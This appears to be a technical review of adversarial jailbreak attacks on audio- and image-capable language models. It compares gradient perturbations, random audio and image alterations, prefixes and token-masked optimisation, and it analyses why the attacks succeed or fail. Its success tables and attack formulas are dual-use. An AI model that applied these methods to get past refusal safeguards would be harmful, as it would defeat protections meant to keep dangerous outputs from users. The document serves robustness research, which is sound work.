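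With GCG, a 16-token suffix succeeded on 90.9% of the test requests with Qwen2-Audio and 59% with Qwen2.5-Omni, but even a 64-token suffix reached only 3.0% on Gemma 3N. Krishnan and colleagues tentatively attribute PGD's weaker results on sound to the speech encoder damping the perturbation. Longer recordings tended to work better than short ones.

The weaker attack still contributed a good deal in JAMA, a method that optimises text and sound together. At each step, JAMA adjusts the sound and then chooses a new suffix with the altered sound in place. It succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as an attack on one input alone. Gemma 3N resisted both separate attacks, but the joint attack succeeded more often when it combined a moderately long suffix with four or eight seconds of altered music. A sound perturbation that rarely works alone can therefore be dangerous to a model that also takes text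 from the attacker.

Krishnan and colleagues also tried optimising the suffix first, without any sound, and then fitting the sound to the finished suffix. This took between a quarter and a sixth of the time, and the success rate was on average about 10 percentage points lower, though in a few cases it was higher. So the sound attack was still useful even when the suffix was chosen without it.

Research from 2023 on image attacks seems to point the other way. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang et al., 2023) both report jailbreaking chatbots with altered images, which worked better than the text attacks of the time. Even combined with results in which text attacks beat audio attacks, these findings don't establish that image attacks work better than audio attacks.

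The argument fails because "text" refers to different attacks. Both papers on pictures appeared in June 2023, and Zou and colleagues published GCG a month later. Write $I$ and $A$ for the success rates of attacks on images and audio, $T_{\text{early}}$ for the text attacks available before GCG, and $T_{\text{GCG}}$ for GCG. The studies support

$$I > T_{\text{early}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{GCG}} > A$$

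Image attacks outperform early text attacks, and GCG outperforms audio attacks, but this would show that $I > A$ only if the early text attacks were at least as strong as GCG, and they are weaker. For example, if early text attacks succeeded on 10% of requests, image attacks on 50%, audio attacks on 70% and GCG on 90%, both comparisons would hold even though audio attacks succeeded more often than image attacks.

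The two comparisons would need to use the same models, requests and budgets, as well as the same text attack. Dou and colleagues describe the attack by Qi and colleagues as using a substantial perturbation, whereas Krishnan and colleagues kept to a budget of 0.001. A direct test would be fairly easy to set up because Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3N also accept images. A researcher could add an image attack to the same experiment and judge all three kinds of input on the same requests.

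### Thousands of random alterations

Attacks without gradients allow a more direct comparison. Hughes and colleagues used the same 159 requests from the HarmBench collection for images, audio and text. For images, they rendered each request as text in random fonts, sizes, colours and positions, on a black background with coloured blocks, and added a short typed instruction to follow what was in the image. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and software then randomly changed the speed, pitch and volume and added background speech, noise and music.

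They stopped trying a request once the model gave a harmful answer or after 7,200 attempts. An automatic judge flagged possible successes and the researchers checked those by hand. Three models took part in both the picture and the sound tests:

| Model | Pictures | Sound | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 59% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 71% | 61% |

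Audio attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on all three models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference was about 54 of the 159 requests, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

The two Gemini rows are the stronger evidence. Hughes and colleagues sent pictures and sound to the same versions of these models, with Google's optional safety filter switched off. For GPT-4o they used two different services. The pictures went to the ordinary model, with a low-fidelity image setting, and the recordings went to the Realtime version, which answers in speech as well as text. Some of the 15-point gap could come from differences between those services. (The paper's introduction gives 72% for sound instead of 71%, a difference of about one request.)

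Comparing image attacks on one model with audio attacks on another would have been misleading, because the model matters more than the kind of input in that comparison. Claude 3 Opus, which was tested on images but not audio, complied with 88% of requests, a higher rate than any model in the audio tests.

The text column also shows that Krishnan and colleagues' ranking of text above sound in gradient attacks is not a general rule. With random alterations, text attacks worked better than sound attacks on GPT-4o but worse on both Gemini models.

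The gap can be expressed as effort instead of success. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate $s$ after $N$ attempts roughly follows

$$-\log s = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and kind of input. Take $b = 0.3$, the value from which they started their fits. Raising success with pictures on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 25% to the 59% that sound achieved would then take about 25 times as many attempts, or 180,000. With $b = 0.2$, it would take about 125 times as many.

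Such estimates could easily be wrong. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 with an average error of 6.3 percentage points for images and 2.5 for audio, but 7,200 is only about seven times as many attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula itself. In tests on open text models, the exponent $b$ changed as the number of attempts grew. Biroli didn't test images or audio, but if their exponents change too, the gap at 7,200 attempts is weak evidence of what would happen at 100,000.

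### Luck, breadth and prefixes

Successful audio attacks worked less reliably when repeated than successful image attacks did. Hughes and colleagues resent each input that had worked once 100 times. On average, the model gave a harmful answer 15% of the time for audio, 25% for images and 30% for text. The image average covers six models, whose rates ranged from 16% for GPT-4o to 32% for GPT-4o mini.

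Audio attacks eventually succeeded on more requests than image attacks, but each success was less reliable. This may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying. If every successful recording had the average repeat rate of 15%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%. For images, with a repeat rate of 25%, it would be 94%. An attacker who can send only one file, or who needs it to work when another person opens it, would do better with an image.

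Audio attacks seem to depend more on chance than image or text attacks do. When Hughes and colleagues minimized the randomness in the models' word choice, success fell more for audio than for images or text. They suggest that heavy filtering of the audio may weaken the alterations, so that success depends more on random variation in the models' wording. The alterations still mattered, because the success rate after 500 attempts was three times as high on GPT-4o, and almost five times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with altered recordings as with the same unaltered recording sent repeatedly.

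Alterations that worked on one spoken request rarely worked on others. Hughes and colleagues sampled 480 random combinations of alterations and applied each to every request. No combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests with either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they searched by hand for combinations that might work broadly, the best reached 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. The high success rates for audio therefore come from trying new alterations for each request, not from finding one that works on most requests. They ran no equivalent test on images, so this limitation may not be specific to audio.

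Adding a second technique can reverse the order. The researchers used another language model to write a prefix, a passage placed before the request to make compliance more likely, and then applied random alterations to the combination. This made the attack much stronger for both kinds of input, as the results after 6,000 attempts show:

| Model and input | Without prefix | With prefix | Attempts with prefix to match the result without |
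| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, pictures | 45.3% | 100% | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, sound | 70.4% | 94.3% | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, sound | 59.1% | 87.4% | 31 |
| GPT-4o, pictures | 54.1% | 81.8% | 327 |

On Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio attacks had a success rate 25 points higher than image attacks without a prefix, but image attacks were ahead by about 6 points with one. The image and audio prefixes were different, so the image attacks may have gained more because their prefix was better. The researchers also changed the image layout, fixing the size and position of the text to make room for the prefix. Still, every image request eventually succeeded with the prefix, so it is hard to explain the original gap by a general resistance of the model to harmful requests in images.

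The researchers also compared spoken and typed versions of the same prefixes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 164 prefixes collected from runs on spoken and typed requests. Of these, 161 worked better when spoken. The average success rate was 33.8% for speech and 5.4% for text. For that model, speaking a request seems to have given the attacker an advantage even before any random alteration.

### Why *Beyond Text* seems to disagree

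*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports results that appear to favour image attacks over audio attacks. On a set of technical requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the paper's best image method succeeded on up to 89% of requests, and plain conversion to speech on up to 25%.

These two success rates are not directly comparable. The 89% is for an altered picture, with the harmful keywords split across several smaller images, on Meta's Llama 4. The 25% is for unaltered synthetic speech on an audio version of GPT-4o. When Kumar and colleagues added an echo to the speech, the success rate on the same technical requests rose to 74% on GPT-4o and reached 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Picture attacks succeeded at most 24% of the time on GPT-4o, much less often than on Llama 4.

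GPT-4o is the only model family they tested with both images and audio. Audio attacks scored at least 50 points higher than image attacks on it, and audio also scored higher in the results of Hughes and colleagues. The GPT-4o models again don't match exactly, since the image tests used a version from August 2024 and the audio tests used an audio preview from October 2024.

The two studies seem to differ on how much a simple alteration of the sound can achieve. Hughes and colleagues found that single alterations raised success by at most about 5 percentage points, while Kumar and colleagues found that an echo added 49 points on GPT-4o. The type of request probably explains much of this difference. On general harmful requests, which are closer to HarmBench, most of Kumar and colleagues' sound alterations succeeded less than 10% of the time. Even plain speech succeeded much more often on their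 technical set than on general requests. The technical set had 600 audio prompts, 100 for each of six versions of the sound. The judging also differed, because Kumar and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer was inappropriate, while Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged answers themselves.

Kumar and colleagues describe Llama 4 as vulnerable to image attacks but robust against audio attacks, and Gemini as the reverse. Their experiments don't support this contrast, because they list Llama 4 only in the image tests and Gemini only in the audio tests. High success rates for image attacks on one company's model and audio attacks on another's could reflect how each company trained its models to refuse. Either kind of attack could still be easier on both models.

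## Whether the number of input values explains the difference

One proposed explanation is that a recording contains more values than an image, and that the number of values an attacker can change affects how hard the attack is. If both claims are true, audio and image attacks should differ in difficulty even when everything else about them is equal.

### Counting the values

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. A recording at 16,000 samples a second has about that many after 9.4 seconds. The version of LLaVA described earlier divides pictures into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, so its input is 336 by 336 pixels. That is 338,688 values, about the same number as in 21.2 seconds of sound.

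Whether sound has more values therefore depends on the length of the clip, and for short clips the first premise is usually false. A three-second request has 48,000 samples, less than a third of the values in the smaller picture and a seventh of those in the larger one. The eight-second clips in the tests by Krishnan and colleagues have 128,000, still fewer than the smaller picture. A 30-second piece for Whisper has 480,000, more than either picture. The comparison favours pictures further in models that process them at their native resolution, since a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has the same number of values as 197 seconds of sound.

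### Why more values help an attacker who has gradients

The second premise is easiest to examine in a model that only adds up its inputs. Suppose the model computes a score $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ from $d$ input values, and the attacker wants to raise it while changing no value by more than $\epsilon$. The best choice is to add $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtract $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total effect is

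$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\delta_i \;=\; \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Engineers usually start a network's training with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that the spread of a neuron's output stays about the same however many inputs it has. The absolute values of $d$ such weights sum to about $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, so the attacker can move the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

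Random noise of the same size does far less. If each value moves by $\epsilon$ up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2} \;=\; \epsilon$$

which doesn't grow with $d$. The best perturbation is thus $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective as random noise. For ten seconds of sound, with 160,000 samples, the ratio is 400. At a budget of 0.001, random noise would typically move the score by 0.001 and the best perturbation would move it by 0.4.

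| Input | Values | Best perturbation relative to random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second of sound | 16,000 | 126 times |
| 3 seconds of sound | 48,000 | 219 times |
| Picture, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 times |
| 10 seconds of sound | 160,000 | 400 times |
| Picture, 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 582 times |
| 30 seconds of sound | 480,000 | 693 times |

More values should therefore make a gradient attack easier, so the large number of samples in a recording does not explain why sound is harder to attack. The count could make sound harder only where a recording has fewer values than a picture, and even then the effect is modest. The linear model predicts a factor of 2.7 between a three-second clip and a 336-pixel picture, and less than 1.1 between an eight-second clip and a 224-pixel picture. The two budgets in the earlier worked example differed by a factor of about six relative to the signal,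 so a researcher's choice of budget can easily matter more than the number of values.

### Whether real networks behave this way

For a small enough perturbation, the loss of a language model with an encoder in front of it changes almost linearly, with the entries of the gradient acting as the weights in a weighted sum. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, examined how those entries shrink as the number of input values $d$ grows. By their account, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had predicted in 2015 that vulnerability would grow in proportion to $d$, but had not allowed for typical weights getting smaller as inputs are added. With that correction, the growth is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

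They proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained similarly structured networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on images without adversarial changes stayed the same at all four sizes.

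Vulnerability rose more slowly with image size when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on images altered with PGD. With strong enough training of this kind, it stopped rising, but accuracy began to fall at about that point. Their proof also does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The transformers in CLIP and Whisper use these connections throughout, so the $\sqrt{d}$ rule is plausible for them but not proven.

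Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, approached the matter from the data instead of the network. They imagined each class of pictures as a cloud of points in a cube with one axis per value. If a classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or lies within a distance $r$ of a misclassified point, with probability at least

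$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the cloud, which equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. The constant in the exponent follows a later correction. The distance $r$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and it can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ when every value may change by $\epsilon$. For a 224 × 224 colour image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, that gives $\pi r^2 \approx 465$, so an evenly spread class would almost certainly be vulnerable, whichever classifier is used.

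That strongly supports the second premise only if $U$ stays small. Almost every point in the cube looks like static, and photographs of dogs are packed very densely into a tiny part of it. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability, and they describe a class of images for which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link.

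A classifier's vulnerability does not have to depend on its number of inputs. Given any classifier for small pictures, we can build one for enlarged pictures in which each pixel becomes a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. The new classifier averages each block and passes the results to the old one. If the attacker changes no value by more than $\epsilon$, no average changes by more than $\epsilon$ either, so the new classifier is exactly as vulnerable as the old one, with $b^2$ times as many inputs. In the linear model, averaging divides each weight among $b^2$ copies, so the sum of absolute weights stays the same.

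This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results. A robust classifier for the enlarged pictures exists, but ordinary training didn't produce it, while training on altered pictures came close. Networks trained in the usual way become more vulnerable as the number of values grows.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both lines of theory on more realistic pictures. They took large photographs of seeds and food, along with pictures made by ten image generators, and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. To estimate how densely each class is packed, they fitted a box around its members at still smaller sizes. The box's volume fell at least exponentially as the number of input values grew. For the seeds at 96 pixels, it averaged about $e^{-80{,}000}$, which makes $U$ so large that the guarantee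 drops far below zero and provides no information.

Attacks nevertheless got easier as the pictures grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four designs with four kinds of training or defence at each picture size. They measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and this fell consistently as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. That gap is important for a comparison with sound, because a spectrogram encoder and an image encoder could differ in either respect. All of this evidence also comes from image classifiers, and none of these papers extends it to jailbreaks through sound.

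### Values that count and values that don't

The number of values in a file can be much larger than the number that affect the model. A recording at 48,000 samples a second has three times as many values as one at 16,000, but Qwen2-Audio's software first resamples it to 16,000, which removes any perturbation confined to the higher frequencies. LLaVA's software also shrinks a large photograph to 336 pixels on a side. The nominal dimension is the number of values in the input, and the effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which a change affects the model.

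The spectrogram lowers the effective dimension further. Qwen2-Audio computes 100 columns of 128 numbers for each second of sound, so 16,000 samples become 12,800 cells. For small changes, at least 3,200 independent directions per second therefore leave the spectrogram unchanged. A 224-by-224-pixel image has as many input values as 11.8 seconds of sound if we count cells, compared with 9.4 seconds if we count samples. This reduction is far too small to explain much, and a gradient attack doesn't spend any of its perturbation on the directions that leave the spectrogram unchanged, because the gradient along them is zero.

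A much tighter restriction would matter. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps pictures at 224 pixels but confines the perturbation to a fixed subspace, so the attacker can combine only a limited number of patterns. In the linear model, if the attacker can combine $k$ random patterns and the perturbation's total power is limited, the best achievable effect shrinks to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its unrestricted size, so about a tenth of the effect remains when $k$ is one hundredth of $d$.

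In the tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, one network received the same number of inputs whatever the size of the original picture. It uses CLIP as its encoder, and software resizes every picture to 224 pixels on each side before CLIP receives it. On pictures of seeds, the squared change needed to fool the undefended version still fell about tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels on each side, so the number of network inputs can't explain the drop. At 64 pixels, however, the attacker controls only 12,288 values, which the software stretches over the 150,528 that CLIP takes in, so the perturbation can contain only coarse patterns. Larger pictures allow finer patterns, but they also show the seeds in more detail, which may have changed what the classifier learned to rely on.

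### Searching without gradients

Extra values can make an attack harder when the attacker can't compute gradients. Suppose a service returned a numerical score with every answer. The attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but this takes one query per value plus one for the original, or 160,001 queries for ten seconds of sound. The 7,200 attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed would cover less than half a second. If the attacker instead tried 7,200 random patterns and combined them according to how each changed the score, the $\sqrt{k/d}$ rule suggests they would get about a fifth of the effect available with the full gradient. Commercial chatbots usually return only text, which makes this kind of search harder.

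Practical attacks avoid the problem by searching over a few settings. Hughes and colleagues, for example, varied speed and pitch in recordings, and fonts and colours in pictures. Doubling the length of a recording adds no new settings to such a search. Hughes and colleagues found that audio attacks succeeded on more requests than image attacks. This is the clearest reported difference between the two, and the number of input values is very unlikely to explain it.

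### What longer recordings show

The linear model predicts that, at a fixed perturbation budget per sample, a gradient attack has twice as much leverage on a recording four times as long.

Krishnan and colleagues found the expected trend and cite earlier work reporting the same on Qwen models. But the failed early experiments in their appendix suggest another explanation. Before optimising any sound, they combined handwritten text jailbreaks with random noise, hoping to distract the model. On Qwen2-Audio, the noise raised the success rate, and longer noise raised it more. Random noise doesn't benefit from the $\sqrt{d}$ effect, so long clips seem to weaken refusals in some other way, at least on that model. The noise had no effect on Google's Gemini.

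In the tests for *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, the researchers hid their perturbations in three spoken phrases. They report that shorter ones did slightly worse, probably because the perturbation had less time to spread over. Their figures hardly support this. Converted from percentages into counts, the successes on 23 requests were as follows, with StrongREJECT (a scoring method that uses GPT-4o) and Llama Guard as judges:

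| Phrase | Omni-3B, StrongREJECT | Omni-3B, Llama Guard | Omni-7B, StrongREJECT | Omni-7B, Llama Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How's the weather today?" | 20 | 21 | 18 | 23 |
| "Hello, how are you today?" | 17 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| "Good morning" | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |

Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Compared with the longer question about the weather, "Good morning" did worse in two columns and better in two, by one or two requests each time. The budget may also have been too large for length to matter. It was 0.2, which is 200 times the one Krishnan and colleagues used, and most attacks succeeded with every phrase.

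On SALMONN-7B, Gupta and colleagues saw no relation between a recording's length and the attack's success. They tested only five recordings, 1 to 19 seconds long, which also differed in content. With a budget of 0.001, the attack succeeded 56.7% of the time on a two-second question about mountains and 26.7% of the time on the 19-second piece of music. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, the music should have given the attacker about three times as much leverage as the question.

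They also placed snippets of different lengths before an unaltered recording and optimised only the snippet, with no limit on its loudness. The strongest attack came from the shortest snippet, which had 160 samples and lasted a hundredth of a second. A two-second snippet could consist of silence followed by those same 160 samples, so it should be able to do about as well. It did worse, probably because the optimiser handled the larger search badly or because results vary a good deal from run to run. Since 160 samples were enough for a jailbreak, a shortage of input values is unlikely to be what limits attacks on sound.

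The starting sound mattered too. Over 1,000 passes of optimisation, an attack that began from silence never exceeded 10%, while one that began from random noise passed 30%. The starting sound would make no such difference in the linear model, where the largest possible change in the score depends only on the weights and the budget. The number of input values therefore doesn't explain why the attack did worse from silence.

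Clip length is an awkward way to vary the number of values, because a longer clip also gives the language model more audio tokens and more seconds of sound. A cleaner experiment would use one eight-second recording and let the attack change every sample, then a random half of them, then a quarter. This would reduce the number of adjustable values without changing the duration or the number of tokens. If the success rate fell only a little, as $\sqrt{d}$ scaling suggests, researchers could largely set aside the number of values as an explanation for why audio and image attacks differ in difficulty.

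## Whether compression in time protects speech encoders

Krishnan and colleagues suspect that speech encoders weaken the perturbations in their sound attack. Compression in time could be the reason, because a speech encoder merges hundreds of samples into each audio token, and small changes to single samples might average out before they reach the language model.

### Values per token

Qwen2-Audio turns each second of audio, which has 16,000 samples, into 100 spectrogram columns, then 50 encoder positions, then 25 audio tokens. Each token therefore covers 640 samples. An image patch in LLaVA has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 values, which is only 8% fewer.

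Newer models compress both audio and images more. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model's audio encoder shrinks the spectrogram eightfold in time before its transformer layers, leaving 12.5 tokens per second of audio. The omni-model in *OmniGround* merges image patches into tokens that each cover 28 × 28 pixels.

| Input | Values per token |
| --- | --- |
| LLaVA, picture | 588 |
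| Qwen2-Audio, sound | 640 |
| Qwen3-Omni, sound | 1,280 |
| *OmniGround*'s omni-model, picture | 2,352 |

These ratios also make the encoders look lossier than they are, because each position holds a whole vector. Chu and colleagues based Qwen2-Audio's encoder on Whisper-large-v3, whose vectors have 1,280 entries.

| Stage in Qwen2-Audio | Positions per second | Numbers per position | Numbers per second |
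| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waveform | 16,000 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Spectrogram | 100 | 128 | 12,800 |
| Encoder positions | 50 | 1,280 | 64,000 |
| After pooling | 25 | 1,280 | 32,000 |

Even after pooling, the encoder produces twice as many numbers per second as the recording has samples. LLaVA's encoder also outputs more numbers than it takes in, turning 338,688 pixel values into 576 vectors of 1,024 entries, or 589,824 numbers. A shorter sequence therefore doesn't by itself mean that an encoder has lost information, though encoders still can.

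Neighbouring positions also share much of their input. *Stride-k Subsampling* calculates that each output position of Whisper's convolutions depends on about 65 milliseconds of sound, although positions are only 20 milliseconds apart. One changed sample can therefore affect three or four positions, and the transformer layers then spread the effect further.

LLaVA and Qwen2-Audio have nearly equal compression ratios, so the amount of merging can't explain why one would be harder to attack than the other. If compression protects speech encoders, it must be because of how they combine the values. Qwen2-Audio combines them by computing a spectrogram, applying a strided convolution and pooling the result.

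### Random and aligned changes

Averaging helps protect an encoder against random noise, but not against a perturbation computed for it. Suppose a step averages eight values, each changed by 0.001. If five went up and three went down, the average rises by 0.00025. If all eight went up, it rises by the full 0.001. With 640 values, random signs typically change the average by $0.001/\sqrt{640}$, or about 0.00004, while aligned signs still change it by 0.001. Encoders compute weighted sums instead of plain averages, but the linear model discussed earlier shows the same contrast.

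In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change on real speech. They used several encoders at once to compute perturbations that push an encoder's vectors away from those of the original recording. One of the encoders was HuBERT, which learns mostly from speech without transcripts and merges 320 samples into each position. The controls were random noise with the same energy as the perturbation and a copy of the perturbation shifted in time.

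| Change to the recording | Word error rate with HuBERT |
| --- | --- |
| Optimised perturbation | 192.8% |
| Optimised perturbation at half amplitude | 59.1% |
| Optimised perturbation, shifted in time | 13.9% |
| Random noise | 9.8% |

At half the noise's amplitude, and so a quarter of its energy, the perturbation still caused six times as many errors. The shifted copy sounded much like the original perturbation, but it no longer lined up with the speech and lost most of its effect. HuBERT's tolerance of noise may come from training as much as from merging, but it didn't extend to a perturbation computed with HuBERT's own gradients.

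### The spectrogram

The spectrogram discards phase, and its mel bands add neighbouring frequencies together, which blurs fine differences in pitch. To see how this affects a perturbation, take one frequency in one window, with amplitude 1, and add a perturbation of amplitude 0.1 at the same frequency. If $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the two, the energy becomes

$$\left|1 + 0.1\,e^{i\varphi}\right|^2 = 1.01 + 0.2\cos\varphi$$

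The combined energy is 1.21 when the two waves are in phase, 0.81 when they are in opposite phase, and 1.01 on average when the phase is random. In a band that adds up several frequencies, the rises and falls in energy caused by random noise largely cancel. An attacker who knows the recording can choose the phases so that the energy changes all go in the same direction. Phase therefore affects the energies in the spectrogram, even though the spectrogram doesn't show phase itself.

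Random noise doesn't vanish either, because it adds energy of its own. The extra 0.01 is 1% of the energy in a loud cell, but in a pause where the original energy was 0.0001, it is a hundredfold increase, which the logarithmic scale turns into a large change in the encoder's input.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues tested the effect of losing phase and fine pitch detail by converting recordings with an optimised perturbation to a mel spectrogram and back to sound. The conversion lowered the word error rate of VibeVoice-ASR, a speech recogniser they had not used to compute the perturbation, from 103.9% to 59.0%. Resampling the recordings instead lowered it to 55.8%. For recordings with random noise, the error rate was 3.9% untreated, 6.6% after conversion and 5.3% after resampling. Losing the detail therefore weakened the optimised perturbation by almost half, but the perturbation remained far more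 harmful than random noise.

That perturbation was not designed to survive the conversion, and an attacker could include the conversion in the optimisation. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for lossy audio codecs, which discard perturbations computed on the waveform but preserve those computed in the codec's own representation.

*GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) added a universal perturbation directly to the spectrogram instead of the waveform. It changed only some of the mel bands and jailbroke four audio-language models on an average of 88.5% of requests. Changing more bands didn't steadily raise the success rate. The steps after the spectrogram evidently offered these models little protection. The result is weaker evidence about whether computing the spectrogram offers protection, because the attack skips that step.

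All four models use Whisper-large-v3 as their encoder, but the most useful bands differed between models. Wang, Na and colleagues ranked the bands by how strongly they affected the jailbreak relative to their effect on Whisper's transcript. If Whisper's compression determined where a model is vulnerable, the rankings should have been more alike, unless further training had changed the encoder substantially.

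### Strided convolution

A convolution with a stride of two computes weighted sums only at every second position. This shortens the sequence but doesn't necessarily smooth it. Suppose neighbouring values change by +0.001, −0.001, +0.001 and −0.001. Keeping every second value gives +0.001 each time, so the rapid alternation becomes a constant shift. This is an example of aliasing, which *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates with wheels that seem to turn backwards in films. Averaging each pair would instead give zero.

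Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks on image classifiers exploit subsampling by concentrating on the values that survive the stride and using the discarded ones to make the change less noticeable. To test this, they added blurring before the subsampling steps of two networks and attacked them on small images with PGD and a one-step method. The networks became more robust even without training on altered images. They also modified the networks' nonlinear steps, so the gain can't all be attributed to the change in subsampling.

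In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), Grabinski and Keuper focused on the downsampling method, and their networks better withstood ordinary image corruptions and attacks. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) points out that the usual strides and pooling layers have no safeguard against aliasing. These studies predate current models and cover only image networks, but they suggest that compression without blurring can make an attack easier.

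Whisper's strided convolution is less vulnerable than the simple example because it combines three neighbouring columns and skips none. Whether it blurs them depends on its weights. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ would cancel the alternating pattern, while weights of ½, 0 and ½ would pass it on in full. Training sets the weights to help recognition, and the design doesn't force them to blur.

The overlap between spectrogram windows may protect speech encoders slightly, by making some perturbations harder to produce in sound than in images. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 25 milliseconds, so an attacker working on the waveform can't freely raise one spectrogram column and lower the next. In LLaVA, each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so an attacker can change any patch without changing its neighbours. The published attacks don't measure the effect of the overlap separately.

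### Pooling after the encoder

Qwen2-Audio's last step pools neighbouring positions in pairs. If it pools by averaging and the errors in the two vectors are independent, the typical error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%. If both vectors have moved in the same direction, the error doesn't shrink at all.

By that stage the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the transformer layers have already mixed information across positions. Zhang, Mi and colleagues compared the vectors of original and altered recordings layer by layer. In HuBERT, the cosine similarity dropped from 0.881 at the input to 0.079 in the last layer. Whisper's early layers changed relatively little, and the similarity was still 0.854 in its last layer. Whisper's word error rate on the same collection of recordings still reached 111%, so a modest average shift was enough to ruin the transcript.

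The shift in Whisper's early layers may be small because the spectrogram and convolutions damped the perturbation, or just because the perturbation itself was small. The comparison has no matching figures for random noise. The later layers amplified what was left of the perturbation. On Qwen2-Audio, which adds pooling to a Whisper-type encoder, the perturbation raised the word error rate from 3.0% to 97.3%. Pooling didn't prevent the transcription errors, but Whisper's encoder was among those used to compute the attack, so this result doesn't show how the attack would perform on an unfamiliar design.

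### How few tokens an attack needs

Compression could also affect attacks by making some stretches of a recording matter far more than others. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, using 50 harmful requests, each read by two synthetic voices. While optimising a perturbation for each recording, they measured each token's "gradient energy", the sum of the squared gradients over the audio samples that feed that token. Over the whole attack, 90% of the energy was in 16% of the tokens on Qwen3-Omni, about 12% on Qwen2.5-Omni and about 10% on LLaMA-Omni.

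Their method, token-aware gradient optimization (TAGO), updates only the stretches with the most energy:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta^{(t)} - \eta\, M^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)}\right)$$

The mask $M^{(t)}$ is 1 for samples that feed the selected tokens and 0 for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient sample by sample. Fang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 and at most 500 steps. They also tried optimising the perturbation over the whole recording, then erasing it everywhere except around the top quarter of tokens. The table gives success rates as scored by automatic judges.

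| Model | All tokens | A quarter of tokens at each step | All tokens, pruned to a quarter afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 87% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65% | 53% | 6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 71% | 72% | 51% |

On Qwen3-Omni, restricting the updates to a quarter of the tokens made the attack succeed on one fewer recording in a hundred and raised the average number of steps from 257 to 323. The success rate was 67% with a tenth of the tokens and still 38% with a twentieth. On Qwen2.5-Omni, restricting the updates to a quarter of the tokens lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points.

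Fang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much each step reduces the loss. If the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough, the guaranteed reduction is proportional to the share of gradient energy that the mask keeps. A quarter of Qwen3-Omni's tokens hold at least about 90% of that energy, so masking the rest shrinks the guaranteed reduction by at most about a tenth. The bound applies only to individual steps and doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed.

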